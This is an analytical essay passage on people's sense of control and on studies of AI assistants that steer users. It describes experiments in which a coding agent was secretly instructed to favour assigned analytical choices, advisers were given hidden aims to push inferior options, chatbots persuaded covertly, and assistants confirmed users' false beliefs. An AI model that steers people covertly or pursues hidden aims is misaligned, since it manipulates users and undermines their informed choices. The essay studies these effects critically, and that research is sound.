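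*Choice blindness* concerns decisions rather than movements. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately on about 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Many of the others gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

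Later experiments, some by other laboratories, have found choice blindness with jam, tea and survey answers, but the share of people who notice the switch varies widely. Of these results, choice blindness is the closest to Ruth's situation because participants had stated a preference and the outcome contradicted it. So when Ruth confidently tells her sister how she chose plan A, her account is weak evidence that the reasons she gives produced the choice. But participants had little at stake in choosing between faces, and Ruth would presumably notice when the first bill came if she had asked for plan B and received plan A.

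Magicians influence the choice itself. In *Influencing choice without awareness*, Olson and colleagues (2015) had a magician flip through a deck of cards and ask people to pick one they saw, while he kept one card in view slightly longer than the rest. People chose that card 98% of the time, and only 9% noticed any influence. A computer version that displayed one card for longer was much less reliable, so the live result depends partly on the performer. The trick shows how easily a person can feel free while someone else determines a choice she has no stake in. Since hardly anyone has a favourite card, it doesn't show that the same method would overcome a strong preference.

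Electrical stimulation can create a similar ambiguity within a single movement. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) placed electrodes on people's arms and used a pulse to make a finger tap when a target appeared. Very early pulses produced the fastest taps but left people feeling that the machine had moved them. When the pulse came 160 milliseconds after the target, people tapped about 80 milliseconds sooner than they would have unaided and had a much stronger sense of having made the tap themselves. The comparator account can explain this, since they were already preparing the movement and the result nearly matched their prediction. The same group has published follow-up work, but that is not independent confirmation. People already intended to make the tap, so the machine controlled its timing but never had to override their intention.

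### When machines do more of the work

Other studies suggest that people do notice a loss of control, at least when they can see a machine taking over. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested 13 people without flying expertise on an aircraft simulator. When another aircraft blocked the route, changing course took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it and pressing a button to engage it. In the first of four conditions, the participant did all three. The computer chose the heading in the second condition, also entered it in the third, and also pressed the button in the fourth, while the participant watched.

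Participants then estimated how long the system had taken to report whether the manoeuvre had worked. Their estimates grew longer with each increase in automation, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as a weakening of binding. With each increase, participants also gave lower ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre. The third condition is the most relevant here because participants still pressed the final button but felt less control than when they had entered the heading themselves.

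The study was small, and automation had no clear effect on time estimates at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. Binding and ratings were strongly correlated for each person, but any two measures that fall together across only four levels of automation will look closely related. The fourth condition lacked a key press, so participants judged the interval from a light and a sound.

Limerick and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which participants clicked on targets with a mouse while the computer gave varying amounts of help with the aiming. Binding persisted with mild assistance but dropped significantly with medium and high assistance, even though the computer was carrying out what the participants intended. They knew that the level of help varied.

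The feeling of control also depends on how well things turn out. Limerick and colleagues describe a joystick experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which binding fell as the computer took over more of the movement, but only when participants missed the target. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a game in which players had to move a dot that responded after a delay. Players felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it obeyed every command.

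The players' sense of control in that last result need not be an illusion. The computer disregarded some of their inputs, but the dot probably went where they wanted more often. Ignoring a player's slips can therefore increase her actual control. But if her sense of control comes from success, she can't use it to tell whether a helper is serving her goal or has quietly chosen one she finds acceptable.

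The 2012 results also suggest why the evidence seems to conflict. Berberian's participants could see the computer choosing the headings, and Coyle's knew they were getting help, but the magician's audience didn't know that he had picked the card. Wegner and Wheatley's theory predicts this contrast, because a cause weakens people's inference that they acted alone only if they can see it. The experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, felt control will fall when an assistant openly takes over a task but may hardly change when it covertly steers the user.

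### When feeling and judgement disagree

The October 2026 study *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* measured both the feeling and the judgement of agency when people gave orders to a machine. In the first of two experiments, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants chose the direction with an arrow key in one condition; in the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked at random. Among the 35 people analysed, binding occurred between the key press and the beep but not between the voice and the moving square.

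In the second experiment, which included 47 people in the analysis, the square became a game character that could win or lose points, and the beep was removed. Participants underestimated the time between their key press and the computer's voice by about 42 milliseconds on average, but showed no binding between the voice and the character's movement. Whether they or the computer chose the direction made no difference to binding.

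Their judgements were more accurate. People mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly denied it when the computer had chosen, even if they won points. The researchers recommend that designers encourage users to reflect on who is responsible for a result, rather than rely on an instinctive sense of it. This advice is reasonable for a game in which everyone knows which key they pressed. It would help Ruth less with the idea-planting assistant, because nothing in their conversation shows why it asked those questions.

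Le and colleagues, at the University of East Anglia, found that the two measures moved in opposite directions. Online participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red and cost them points. They worked either alone or with "Bobby", a program with a smiling face that might stop the circle first. The researchers analysed only trials in which participants stopped the circle themselves. In the first experiment, with 123 people, average ratings of control fell from 68.7 out of 100 alone to 63.5 with Bobby. In the second, with 102 people, they fell from 71.6 to 62.0. When Bobby only watched, ratings hardly changed.

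Binding grew stronger with Bobby in both experiments, possibly because participants now had a real choice between acting and leaving the job to him. But the evidence for this increase was much weaker than for the fall in ratings. The increase also fits poorly with an experiment by Obhi and Hall, described by Limerick and colleagues, in which binding vanished when people worked with a computer partner, even on trials where they knew they had caused the tone.

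In the East Anglia ratings, people both underestimated and overestimated their control. They rated it lower with Bobby than alone, even though they carried out the action in the same way. When they only watched a circle stop by itself, they still rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average. Some may have misunderstood the question or avoided the low end of the scale. Even so, a rating of 60 in a product survey is hard to interpret if people give 32 to something they had no part in.

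A company trying to show that its assistant leaves users feeling in control could therefore get different results from the two measures. For personal decisions, the judgement seems more relevant, because people rely on it when they defend a choice, take responsibility for it or decide whether to seek another opinion. Binding is useful for studying how a key press or a cursor feels.

### From laboratory cues to everyday devices

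Madary (2022), in *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction*, argues that phones and computers routinely produce a false feeling of control. He begins with two cues that strengthen the feeling in experiments: predictability, as in the comparator account, and fluency, the ease of selecting an action. In one study he cites, people pressed the left or right button indicated by an arrow and then saw a colour. They felt more control over the colour when another arrow, flashed too briefly to notice, had pointed the same way.

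Madary notes that Apple and Microsoft tell developers in their design guidelines to make apps familiar, predictable and effortless, and that Apple also mentions making people feel that they are in control. He argues that ordinary software therefore supplies the cues that produce a feeling of agency. He doesn't accuse either company of trying to deceive anyone, since people also just prefer apps that are easy to use.

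Good cues alone don't make the feeling of control false, so Madary also relies on a model by the psychologists Norman and Shallice, in which familiar objects trigger habitual actions unless conscious attention holds them back. He argues that phone users often lack this attention. In a study by Heitmayer and Lahlou, 37 people wore small cameras on their glasses and later discussed the recordings. Many picked up their phones out of habit. One described reaching for the phone to check the weather, going through Instagram and Facebook, and only then remembering the weather. Madary concludes that such people are reacting to the screen while feeling that they are in control.

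There is fairly good evidence for unsupervised phone use, but only indirect evidence that it comes with a false sense of control. Heitmayer and Lahlou didn't measure the sense of agency while people scrolled. All but two of their participants said they spent too much time on their phones, which suggests they didn't firmly believe they were in control. They may have felt in control during each swipe and lost confidence only when they looked back. That would fit the distinction between feeling and judgement, but the illusion would then be less complete than Madary suggests.

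Madary also infers too much from everyday slips, such as the man who meant to take off his shoes and took off his socks as well. The people in these cases didn't report feeling that an outside force was in control, so Madary concludes that they had a sense of agency. But they may have had no particular experience of control at the time.

Predictability and fluency are also signs of real control. A light switch that works every time feels responsive because it is, and people would have less control over an unpredictable app. These cues are therefore poor evidence of an illusion unless something else shows that the person isn't directing the activity. These cues also don't always produce the feeling of control. In the October 2026 experiments, the computer reliably carried out the direction participants had chosen, yet binding didn't extend to the final movement.

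Madary acknowledges in a footnote that most of the laboratory evidence covers periods of seconds or less, whereas people explain their phone use through longer stories about themselves. A person may control each tap in an hour of scrolling but not the hour as a whole, and evidence about the taps can't show which kind of control they feel they have. Haggard makes a similar distinction between control over a simple movement and over the larger goal it serves, and notes that few experiments have studied the two together.

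Madary sees no reason to suspect an illusion when someone picks up a phone for a specific purpose, such as checking the forecast, and puts it down when she has the answer. Ruth seems to qualify for this exemption, because she consults the assistant to choose a health plan, pays attention throughout and stops when she has chosen. Her definite goal protects her from drifting into some other activity, but the idea-planting assistant can still steer her within the activity she chose by determining which considerations come to her mind.

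## What happens when AI assistants steer people who feel in charge

Experiments with cursors, cards and photographs show that people can misjudge their own part in a result, but those tasks differ greatly from choosing a health plan with a chatbot's help. In more recent studies, people worked with assistants that quietly favoured one side. One of these studies is especially close to Ruth's case because its decisions had two defensible options.

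### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Herdagdelen and colleagues recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) describes their task in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家*. Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative, subsidises an optional advisory service for its members and must decide whether to extend it to every farm or close it. Its board wants to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Each participant acted as lead analyst and had to estimate the gain, provide a confidence interval and make a recommendation. They worked with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs code on request.

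Turner (2026) describes the job's five decisions in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The analysts could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare the farms' productivity levels after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much each group had changed over time. They could assess all the members or only the farms that had enrolled, and they could weight farms by production or count each one equally. The fifth decision was whether to recommend extending the service or closing it.

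For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent its side, and also told it to stay honest, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data clearly went against it, according to the German site KIberblick (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*. Much like Ruth's one-sided assistant, the agent made a truthful case for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

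On the first four decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. This overstates the agent's effect, because participants who ignored an agent that picked sides at random would still match it half the time. If 86% follow the agent whichever side it takes, then 86% choose option A when it favours A and 14% choose A when it favours B, so the agent's influence is the difference, 72 percentage points.

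Influence = 0.86 − (1 − 0.86) = 0.72

This matches the 72 percentage points that Herdagdelen and colleagues report. It is as if the coin settled 72 of every 100 decisions and the analysts settled the other 28 without regard to it. Half of those 28 would agree with the coin by chance, so 86 decisions would match it in total. Because influence and user control can't add up to more than 1, the analysts' own views made an average difference of at most about 0.28, and possibly much less.

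KIberblick reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that disagreement made a switch 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did. But the agent stated its preference before the analyst did in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers suspect that many analysts had no opinion yet. If so, the agent mostly supplied a preference where the analyst had none, as it would for a user whose reasons favour neither plan, and only sometimes overrode an existing view.

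Ordinary agents also fill this gap. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Fifty analysts using the unmodified product would therefore probably get similar advice and reach similar results, and someone comparing their reports might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus.

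The agent's lean had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, moving it by 17 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The study had only 50 recommendations, compared with 200 analytical decisions, so this estimate is much less precise and doesn't show that the agent had no effect. The researchers also tested whether the lean could lead people to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support. The estimated effect was 23 points, but this was even less certain (p = 0.110).

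But the earlier choices had helped produce the number that analysts could compare with the board's target when they reached the recommendation. In an unplanned analysis, the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more popular one. An agent that wanted the service closed might do better to argue about how to measure productivity than to argue for closing it. The analyst would still be free to recommend either policy, just as Ruth is free to reject the one plan left after an assistant's questions have eliminated the other.

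### Whose analysis was it?

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes code and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Many participants seem to have viewed their own work this way. Afterwards, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody guessed that someone had assigned the agent its views, and those who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendations as the rest. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

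These figures are less damning than they look because they concern different decisions. The 52% refers to the recommendation, on which the agent's direct effect was small and uncertain, while the 72 points come from the four earlier decisions. An analyst could believe, without contradiction, that the recommendation was hers and that the agent had chosen the weighting. Also, only about half the participants claimed the recommendation as mainly their own.

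The 15% is also ambiguous. People asked to justify a method usually give reasons for it and may not think to say who suggested those reasons, just as a student explaining a proof doesn't normally name her teacher. The participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately, unlike the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen. Because they didn't mention the agent, a reader of their explanations would have missed its influence, but some of them may have been aware of it.

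A study of estate agents, described by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, gives clearer evidence of denial. Researchers gave people property listings with altered prices. Agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience relied on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it and said they had used the neighbourhood, the features of the property and their professional judgement. Experience seems to have made the agents better at explaining their judgements without making them less dependent on the listed prices.

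According to 凤凰网, research experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence in the Greenfields trial either, nor did education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans, but it gives no support to the idea that professionals can be relied on to notice such influence themselves. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them.

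The agent also made the work much better in some respects. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If Greenfields were a real cooperative, its members might reasonably prefer a steered analysis that works to an independent one with a serious flaw.

That is a good argument for using the agent, but not for following its leans. A coding error is a mistake whoever looks at it, but a coin flip had settled the choice between two defensible weightings, so the agent's lean carried no information about which was better. The analysts had no way to know this. Someone who has watched an agent get the code right for half an hour has some reason to trust its choice of weighting too, so their deference may have been quite sensible.

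The trial's artificial features probably affected the size of the result. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which an ordinary assistant may do less persistently. They used a single task with synthetic data. Participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, whereas someone who had spent ten years with the cooperative might already have had firm opinions about how to measure a farm's productivity. Just under a third of participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had begun. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic and the third was in its fellowship programme, though the company had no obvious interest in finding that its product sways experts this much.

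### Words that appear as people type

An assistant can also influence people without giving advice. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society while a program suggested how to continue their sentences. When the suggestions favoured one side, the texts did too, and the writers' answers to a later survey shifted in the same direction.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues built on this work in a March 2026 *Science Advances* paper on 2,582 people writing about contested social issues. Participants' attitudes moved towards the position the AI's suggestions favoured. Most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them, and warning people about the bias did not reduce the effect.

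A tired writer may accept a suggestion just to finish a sentence, without agreeing with it. The attitude survey contained no suggestions, so a change in people's survey answers is better evidence that their views had changed. Their views may have changed because they treated the finished text as a record of what they thought, since they had written it or at least let it stand.

The experiments measured awareness, which differs from a feeling of control. A writer might miss the bias and still feel that the program was doing most of the writing, or spot it at once but feel fully in charge because she could reject each suggestion with a keystroke. For Ruth, the closest equivalent would be an assistant that helped her write an email to her sister about the two plans. By completing her sentences about premiums, it could help form her opinion before she asked for any advice.

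### Advisers that wanted the worse option

In a September 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied advice meant to lead people astray. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment. The 233 participants considered decisions about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be best, so participants could be said to have chosen wrongly, unlike the analysts and the writers. The worse products included one that didn't exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The worse ways of handling a problem included avoiding it and blaming oneself.

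Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. A second had a hidden aim. Its instructions gave it 100 points if the participant ended up with a particular inferior option, 50 for another inferior option, and none for the best. A third had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics. All three had a profile of the participant's personality.

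The two advisers with a hidden aim multiplied people's odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. If 20% of people would otherwise have preferred a worse option, multiplying the odds by 5 would raise that to 56%. The largest actual shifts were 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The added tactics did not reliably increase the effect, so most of it seems to have come from the hidden aim. An assistant might therefore steer people towards worse options without using any technique that they or an inspector would recognise as a trick.

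Most participants still called these advisers helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% said so of the two advisers with a hidden aim, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one; for emotional decisions, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. So people noticed something, at least when money was involved, and some mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked. But a company that had only a biased adviser could see a rating of almost 87% and have little reason to worry unless it also had the neutral adviser's rating. For emotional decisions, even that comparison could show a difference of less than one percentage point.

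The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to pay for the fitness tracker or speak to the friend. Someone spending her own money might check whether a product exists before buying it. The helpfulness ratings are also a poor measure of felt control. Ruth might find the open adviser very helpful because it relieved her of part of the decision.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

A large field experiment seems to point the other way. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's own view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing this. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

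Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's attitudes vary), while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on anyone in ordinary life.

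People may hold political opinions more firmly than opinions about crop yields, which may explain some of the difference in results between this experiment and the Greenfields trial. It can't explain the gap within the experiment, because participants were randomly assigned to the open conversation. They presumably held their views just as firmly as the stealth group, yet their views moved about ten times as far.

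The amount of argument is a better candidate. People may go weeks without mentioning economic policy to a chatbot, and when they do, a remark that fits naturally into the answer can't contain much argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers largely by supplying more information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI restricted to human speed and message length. If an assistant persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, it loses its main advantage when it has to persuade covertly.

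Experiments on conspiracy beliefs also suggest that an AI's persuasiveness depends more on what it says than on hiding its intent to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Telling people beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by about 9 points. When the AI argued without facts, belief fell by less than 4 points. However, an AI told to be brief did no worse than the standard version, although it used half as many words and made about a third fewer factual claims. Even the brief version made nearly 18 factual claims per conversation, far more than anyone could slip unnoticed into a chat about something else.

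Attention may matter as much as volume. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that people in experiments volunteer to read long, dense messages, tend to trust the source, and may not feel strongly about the subject. Political campaigns have to find an audience first. One that used AI chatbots for text messages in the 2026 US midterm elections got a reply from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Only 10% to 20% of those who replied, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

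People who consult an assistant about a decision are already paying attention to it. Ruth asks about the plans herself, needs an answer before enrolment closes, and may have no settled view. The analysts were in a similar position. They had a report to finish, the task required them to make each disputed decision, and the agent usually gave its opinion first. Someone chatting about dinner can ignore an aside about economic policy, but an analyst can't hand in an estimate without choosing how to measure productivity.

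The studies also measured different outcomes. Velez and colleagues looked for a change in attitudes, whereas an analyst could follow the agent without changing her mind. We therefore can't tell from comparing the two studies how much of the gap is due to secrecy, the subject, prior opinions or the pressure to decide. No single experiment has varied all of these. For now, the evidence suggests only that assistants have much more power over decisions people bring to them than over subjects the assistants have to raise covertly.

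### Conversations outside the laboratory

Records of ordinary use can't measure the effect of giving an assistant an aim, as experiments do, but they show what people ask for. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using other language models to classify them so that no one had to read users' messages. The classifiers checked for three risks: that a user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or hand over actions that ought to express her values. The study calls these risks "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation rarely shows what a person values or what she did next.

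Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and each of the three kinds appeared in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand. At 100 million conversations a day, though, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. The low software figure is compatible with the Greenfields trial, where a coding agent settled most of the disputed decisions, because the classifiers checked for threats to a person's beliefs and values, and the screening step was designed to exclude purely technical work.

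In many of these conversations, the influence came more from the user than from the assistant. When the risk was false belief, the assistant most often confirmed something the user had already suggested, and it seldom invented facts. Users repeatedly asked for verdicts on their partners, messages to send and instructions, and they rarely argued with the answers. When they treated Claude as an authority, they most often saw it as an expert, a mentor or an adviser. A user who wants her suspicions confirmed has a good deal of influence over the conversation, which makes it different from one in which an assistant leads everyone to plan A.

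The finding mentioned earlier, that users tend to approve of potentially disempowering exchanges, comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations and held for all three kinds of risk. Ratings were low among people who had apparently acted against their values, partly because the classifier counted expressions of regret as a sign that they had done so. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, which is more telling because a person who has come to believe something false has no reason to be dissatisfied.

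These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those people would have rated a more careful reply. According to the study, some may want to defer, which is no more a problem in itself than trusting a doctor is.

The study partly tests the worry that training on approval strengthens this behaviour. Developers often train a second program, a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the assistant to score well with it. The researchers invented 360 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies barely changed as the sets grew. So this preference model didn't show the bias found in the raw ratings, but it didn't correct the behaviour either. It had been trained to reward honesty and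 harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and a company that relied on thumbs-up ratings alone might get a worse result.

These risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the people who leave ratings may have changed and users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The classifiers' labels were also fairly imprecise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a case labeled "moderate" could easily be mild.

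### Unaware, satisfied or in charge

Only one of these studies included a question about something close to felt control. The others measured different things, so we can't say that all these people felt in control while an assistant steered them.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What it reveals about people's experience | Could people have just gone along? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Choices in an analysis | Felt authorship of the recommendation, and confidence | Yes |
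| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Attitudes after writing | Awareness of bias and influence | Less likely |
| Sabour and colleagues | Preferences before and after advice | Whether the adviser seemed helpful | Yes |
| Velez and colleagues | Political attitudes | Little, since the main results are about attitudes | Less likely |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Risks in real conversations | Approval, and sometimes regret | Yes |

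Being unaware of an assistant's influence, being satisfied with the assistant and feeling that a decision was one's own don't always go together. Ruth might know that her assistant favours plan A and dislike its tone, yet be certain that she made up her own mind. She might also be delighted with the assistant and unaware that it favours either plan, but feel that she simply did as it suggested. A study that finds only that she was delighted, or only that she was unaware, doesn't show whether she felt in charge. Even the analysts' ratings of authorship don't show how it felt to work with the agent, because they were made afterwards.

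The last column concerns a further ambiguity, which is whether analysts were persuaded or deferred to the agent. A persuaded analyst thinks weighting farms by production is the better method, while one who deferred has no such opinion and let the agent decide, perhaps to save time. Herdagdelen and colleagues say their results don't distinguish the two. The coin has the same influence in both cases, but someone who knowingly leaves a minor decision to an agent has chosen how to decide it, while someone who hears a one-sided case and believes it may never realise there was a decision to hand over.

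People who don't bother to argue with an AI can end up agreeing with it, at least on questions few people care deeply about. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, though a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people assumed that an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in trying to change it.

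A follow-up to the Greenfields trial could distinguish the analysts the agent had persuaded from those who had only gone along with it. A few weeks later, the researchers could give the same analysts a similar job for another cooperative, without the agent. Those it had persuaded should mostly choose the same methods again and be able to defend them, while the others would have to decide which methods to use for the first time.

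## Is the feeling of control enough?

The arrangement worked rather well for the Greenfields analysts, whether the agent persuaded them or they merely went along with it. Few of their analyses had serious flaws, and about half of the analysts felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's, so one could fairly ask what they had lost.

The feeling view, which treats the sense of control as enough, can be put as an argument with three premises:

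1. *Value.* Control over a decision is worth having only for the wellbeing and the results it brings.
2. *Wellbeing.* Feeling in control brings the wellbeing, whether or not the control is real.
3. *Results.* A capable assistant gets people results at least as good as they would get by deciding for themselves.

If all three are true, a person who feels in control and has a capable assistant loses nothing when she loses actual control.

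The argument is strongest in a version of Ruth's case where the sliders still do nothing but the assistant can forecast medical bills. It predicts that Ruth will need $9,000 of care next year and presents plan B as her match. Ruth enjoys setting the sliders, saves $2,980 and never finds out that the sliders don't work. She couldn't have forecast the bills herself, so real control might well have left her poorer.

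### Evidence from nursing homes

*Preserving Human Agency When AI Makes the Decisions*, an article by the behavioural science consultancy The Decision Lab, claims that wellbeing depends on feeling agency, not on the actual ability to decide. Its example is a person who is free to do whatever she wants but would probably be unhappy because her actions keep having consequences she didn't intend. But she also lacks actual control, since what happens to her hardly depends on her priorities, so the example doesn't separate the feeling of control from actual control.

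The best-known experiment took place in a Connecticut nursing home. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide. At a meeting on one floor, the home's administrator stressed that residents were responsible for themselves, and they got choices to make and a plant to look after. At a meeting on another floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and the staff looked after the plants. The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active and had a greater sense of wellbeing. The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, gives happiness ratings for 45 residents. Three weeks after the meetings, the average had risen from 6.31 to 6.65 on the floor with more responsibility and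 fallen from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other.

Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor. Rodin and Langer reported a z-score of 3.14 for the difference, which chance alone would produce about once in 600 tries, but they had miscalculated. Green (2014), a psychologist who looked up the published correction, reports that the score fell to 1.74, which chance would produce about 8 times in 100. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, concludes that there was no effect on mortality, but 20 deaths are too few to establish that either.

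Hall has a better objection to the design. The researchers assigned whole floors, not individuals, so kinder staff or more sunlight on one floor could explain a difference between the groups. Comparing each floor with its own earlier scores accounts for lasting differences like these, but not for changes during the study, such as the arrival of a new nurse.

Even if the benefits were real, they don't show that the feeling of control was enough. The residents heard a message that they were responsible and also got real choices, so nobody can tell which of the two helped. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, a smaller later study with 14 people in each group, also combined the two. To separate their effects, researchers would need one group that heard the message but got no new choices, and another that got the choices without the message.

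The psychologist Richard Schulz came closer to separating actual control from the feeling of it in another 1976 experiment, in which college students visited residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Others got visits on the same schedule and knew about them in advance but had no say, and a third group got visits at random times. Both the residents who chose and those who only knew when to expect visits did better than those visited at random. Predictability may therefore account for much of the benefit that people credit to control, which would weaken the case that either kind of control is essential to wellbeing.

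Schulz and Barbara Hanusa then followed the residents for several years after the visits had stopped. The two groups that had benefited declined, while the others stayed about the same. This may mean that giving people control and then taking it away can leave them worse off than never giving it. But these residents had also lost their visitors, so loneliness could explain the decline. If losing control was the cause, a sense of control could also leave users worse off when it ends, whether because a company stops maintaining the product or because they discover how it works.

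### Controls that do nothing

Some everyday designs give people a feeling of control but hardly any actual control, like the crossing button at lights on a fixed timer. According to the Prindle Institute (2016), 51 of 70 employers in one survey had installed dummy office thermostats, which reportedly cut service calls by over 75%. The drop in calls doesn't show that people were more comfortable. Some may have felt better after turning the dial, and others may have given up. The calls had also been a way for building managers to learn that the heating had failed.

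*The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found a similar effect on social media. People were more satisfied with a feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. A slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were, but actually shuffled them, raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. This would be good evidence for the wellbeing premise if it held up.

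*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a larger test with Vaccaro on the team, found little placebo effect. In the study, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a fake slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting. The largest average difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Fewer than a third of the people who had a slider touched it. Among those who did, using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. A follow-up with 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds also found little difference.

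To explain the gap, Hsu and colleagues suggest that the fake slider may have satisfied people in the earlier study because it was useful. People saw only ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought up new ones. In the new study, they could scroll instead. But the working slider barely improved satisfaction either, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that real control makes people happier, at least over one minute of Twitter.

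A defender of the feeling view could reply that a harmless pretence can protect more than wellbeing. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) uses the term *benevolent deception* for deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, an article about the paper, describes a bus stop outside a senior centre in Düsseldorf where no bus ever stops. Patients with dementia who wander off, trying to get home, see the sign and wait there until someone gently invites them back inside.

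The bus stop is hard to object to because the patients could not safely have used the control that the sign appears to offer, and the likely alternative was a police search. Ruth, by contrast, can choose a health plan. Hsu and colleagues think fake settings on social media are rarely justified, because users want such different things from a feed that one deception is unlikely to suit them all. They allow for exceptions, such as a platform that tells someone who has been scrolling through bad news for hours that there is nothing new to see. These exceptions apply only if the user would agree to the arrangement to protect her own health.

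### How little control people will settle for

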